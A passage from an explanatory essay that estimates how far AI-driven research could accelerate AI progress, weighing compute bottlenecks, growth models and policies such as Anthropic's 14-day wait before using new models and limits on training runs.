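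These figures allow a rough estimate of how much progress still depends on outside inputs, meaning more chips, data or people. At 9 percent, each point of progress from outside inputs leads to about 0.6 more points through better research, then another 0.35, and so on, approaching a total of 2.4 points. Outside inputs therefore directly supply about 40 percent of progress, and AI's feedback supplies the rest. At 5 percent, the total is about 1.5 points and outside inputs supply two-thirds. In either case, if outside inputs stopped growing, each round would add less than the last and progress would gradually fade.

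The same arithmetic helps explain METR's result. An effect of about 8 percent per point would double the long-run pace of progress, but it is only half the effect needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

But the effect is probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic staff now report a 12-fold productivity gain, three times the figure from the spring. If these reports are accurate, the increase would meet the threshold as long as Anthropic's models gained no more than about seven points over the same period. The models have been improving quickly and may well have gained more, and the reports may still be too optimistic.

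A self-sustaining acceleration could also be short. Suppose training a model requires two processes that take 50 days each, and AI is good at improving only the second. Making that process ten times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 55, but no further improvement can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call these short accelerations growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where researchers can check results easily, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of networks.

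### When AI researchers need more chips

AI could keep improving itself on existing hardware if better thinking can replace experiments, for example by ruling out bad ideas before anyone tests them. Otherwise, millions of AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for an answer in data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, during which compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to researchers when pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. A value above 1 means that researchers and compute can readily replace each other, while a value near 0 means that more of one is useless without more of the other.

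Their two models give opposite results. The first measures research compute in operations and finds an elasticity of 2.58. The second counts how many experiments that compute can run at close to the size of the newest AI models. Operations have become cheaper, but AI models have grown so quickly that each such experiment costs more than before. The second model's elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

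The next table shows how much this matters if labour and compute start with equal weight and a company increases its research labour without buying any chips.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (first model) | 4.6× | 330× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0 (close to the second model) | 1× | 1× |

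With an elasticity below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers the company runs. An explosion on fixed hardware would then be possible only if each discovery made the next ones so much easier that human researchers could have set one off themselves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. If they are right, self-improvement needs continued investment, which in turn benefits from self-improvement.

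Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10 percent for final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but could badly distort the second model if it changed over time. In TasteVal, better choices of experiments saved compute, which is some direct evidence of substitution, but only on problems that fit on one chip.

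AI researchers might also find algorithms that existing hardware is too small to use. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, but then doubling T to 20 raises it to 400. The transformer has behaved a little like this, because its advantage grows with scale. But developers may have found such algorithms because they expected to keep scaling, and they might look for other kinds if they could not get more compute.

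*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models self-improvement and investment together. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on AI trends, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. A singularity here is the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite, which is impossible in reality.

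The simulation assumes far more automation than METR describes at Anthropic, so the six years would start from a level of automation that no company has clearly reached. The simulation is also weak evidence that AI could improve itself without new investment, since part of the growth comes from spending the economy's extra output on research. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but they do not establish whether AI would do so.

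### Keeping AI out of AI research

If governments or companies banned the use of AI in AI research, the broad version of the investment question would describe an actual policy. Anthropic's progress would fall from 1.9 times its earlier pace to about 1.2 times if AI's share of the speedup is 80 percent, as METR estimates, or to about 1.5 times using Tadepalli's lower share. These figures assume that Anthropic would keep buying as much research compute. The ban would not erase what AI had already helped to discover.

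Anthropic has begun a very small version of such a rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

The 14-day wait probably slows Anthropic only slightly. If AI's efficiency at research doubles every three months, a model that is two weeks behind is about 10 percent less efficient. Even if Anthropic did no research during the wait, a 75-day cycle between models would lengthen only to 89 days, and its researchers can keep using the previous model. The wait would have a larger effect on runaway improvement. If AI shortened the cycle to two weeks, the wait could nearly double the time between models.

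A permanent rule would have to define what counts as AI research. In TasteVal, human experts chose the experiments and an AI wrote the code, which suggests one possible line. A company could let AI write code but forbid it to choose or interpret experiments. Enforcing the rule would be hard, since a researcher who asks a model why an experiment failed may get a suggestion for the next one.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that depends on a similar distinction. Cotra says the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than compute or other inputs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had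 already crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models.

### Limits on training

A limit on training, by contrast, stops investment from producing larger models but lets AI keep improving the algorithms. The next table uses the past decade's growth rates and assumes that AI has doubled the pace of progress entirely through better algorithms.

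| Rule | Training compute, per year | Algorithmic efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 3.75× | 34× | 127× |
| No AI in AI research | 3.75× | 3× | 11× |
| No growth in training runs | 1× | 34× | 34× |
| Both limits | 1× | 3× | 3× |

On these assumptions, effective compute would grow faster under a cap on training runs than it did before AI started helping with research. The cap would slow this growth more if the best new algorithms work well only in larger models. But it might also help researchers, because experiments at the size of the newest models would stop getting more expensive, so a company could run more of them as its budget grew.

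Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Delaying one large training run matters less if the company keeps finding ways to make the run more effective.

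Tadepalli's analysis supports rules that restrict research compute instead, which would slow both human and AI researchers. How well they would work depends on whether AI can replace most experiments with better reasoning, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle. If it can, companies could get around much of the limit by running more AI researchers, unless the rule also covered the chips those researchers run on. If experiments are essential, the limit would cap self-improvement even with unlimited AI labour.
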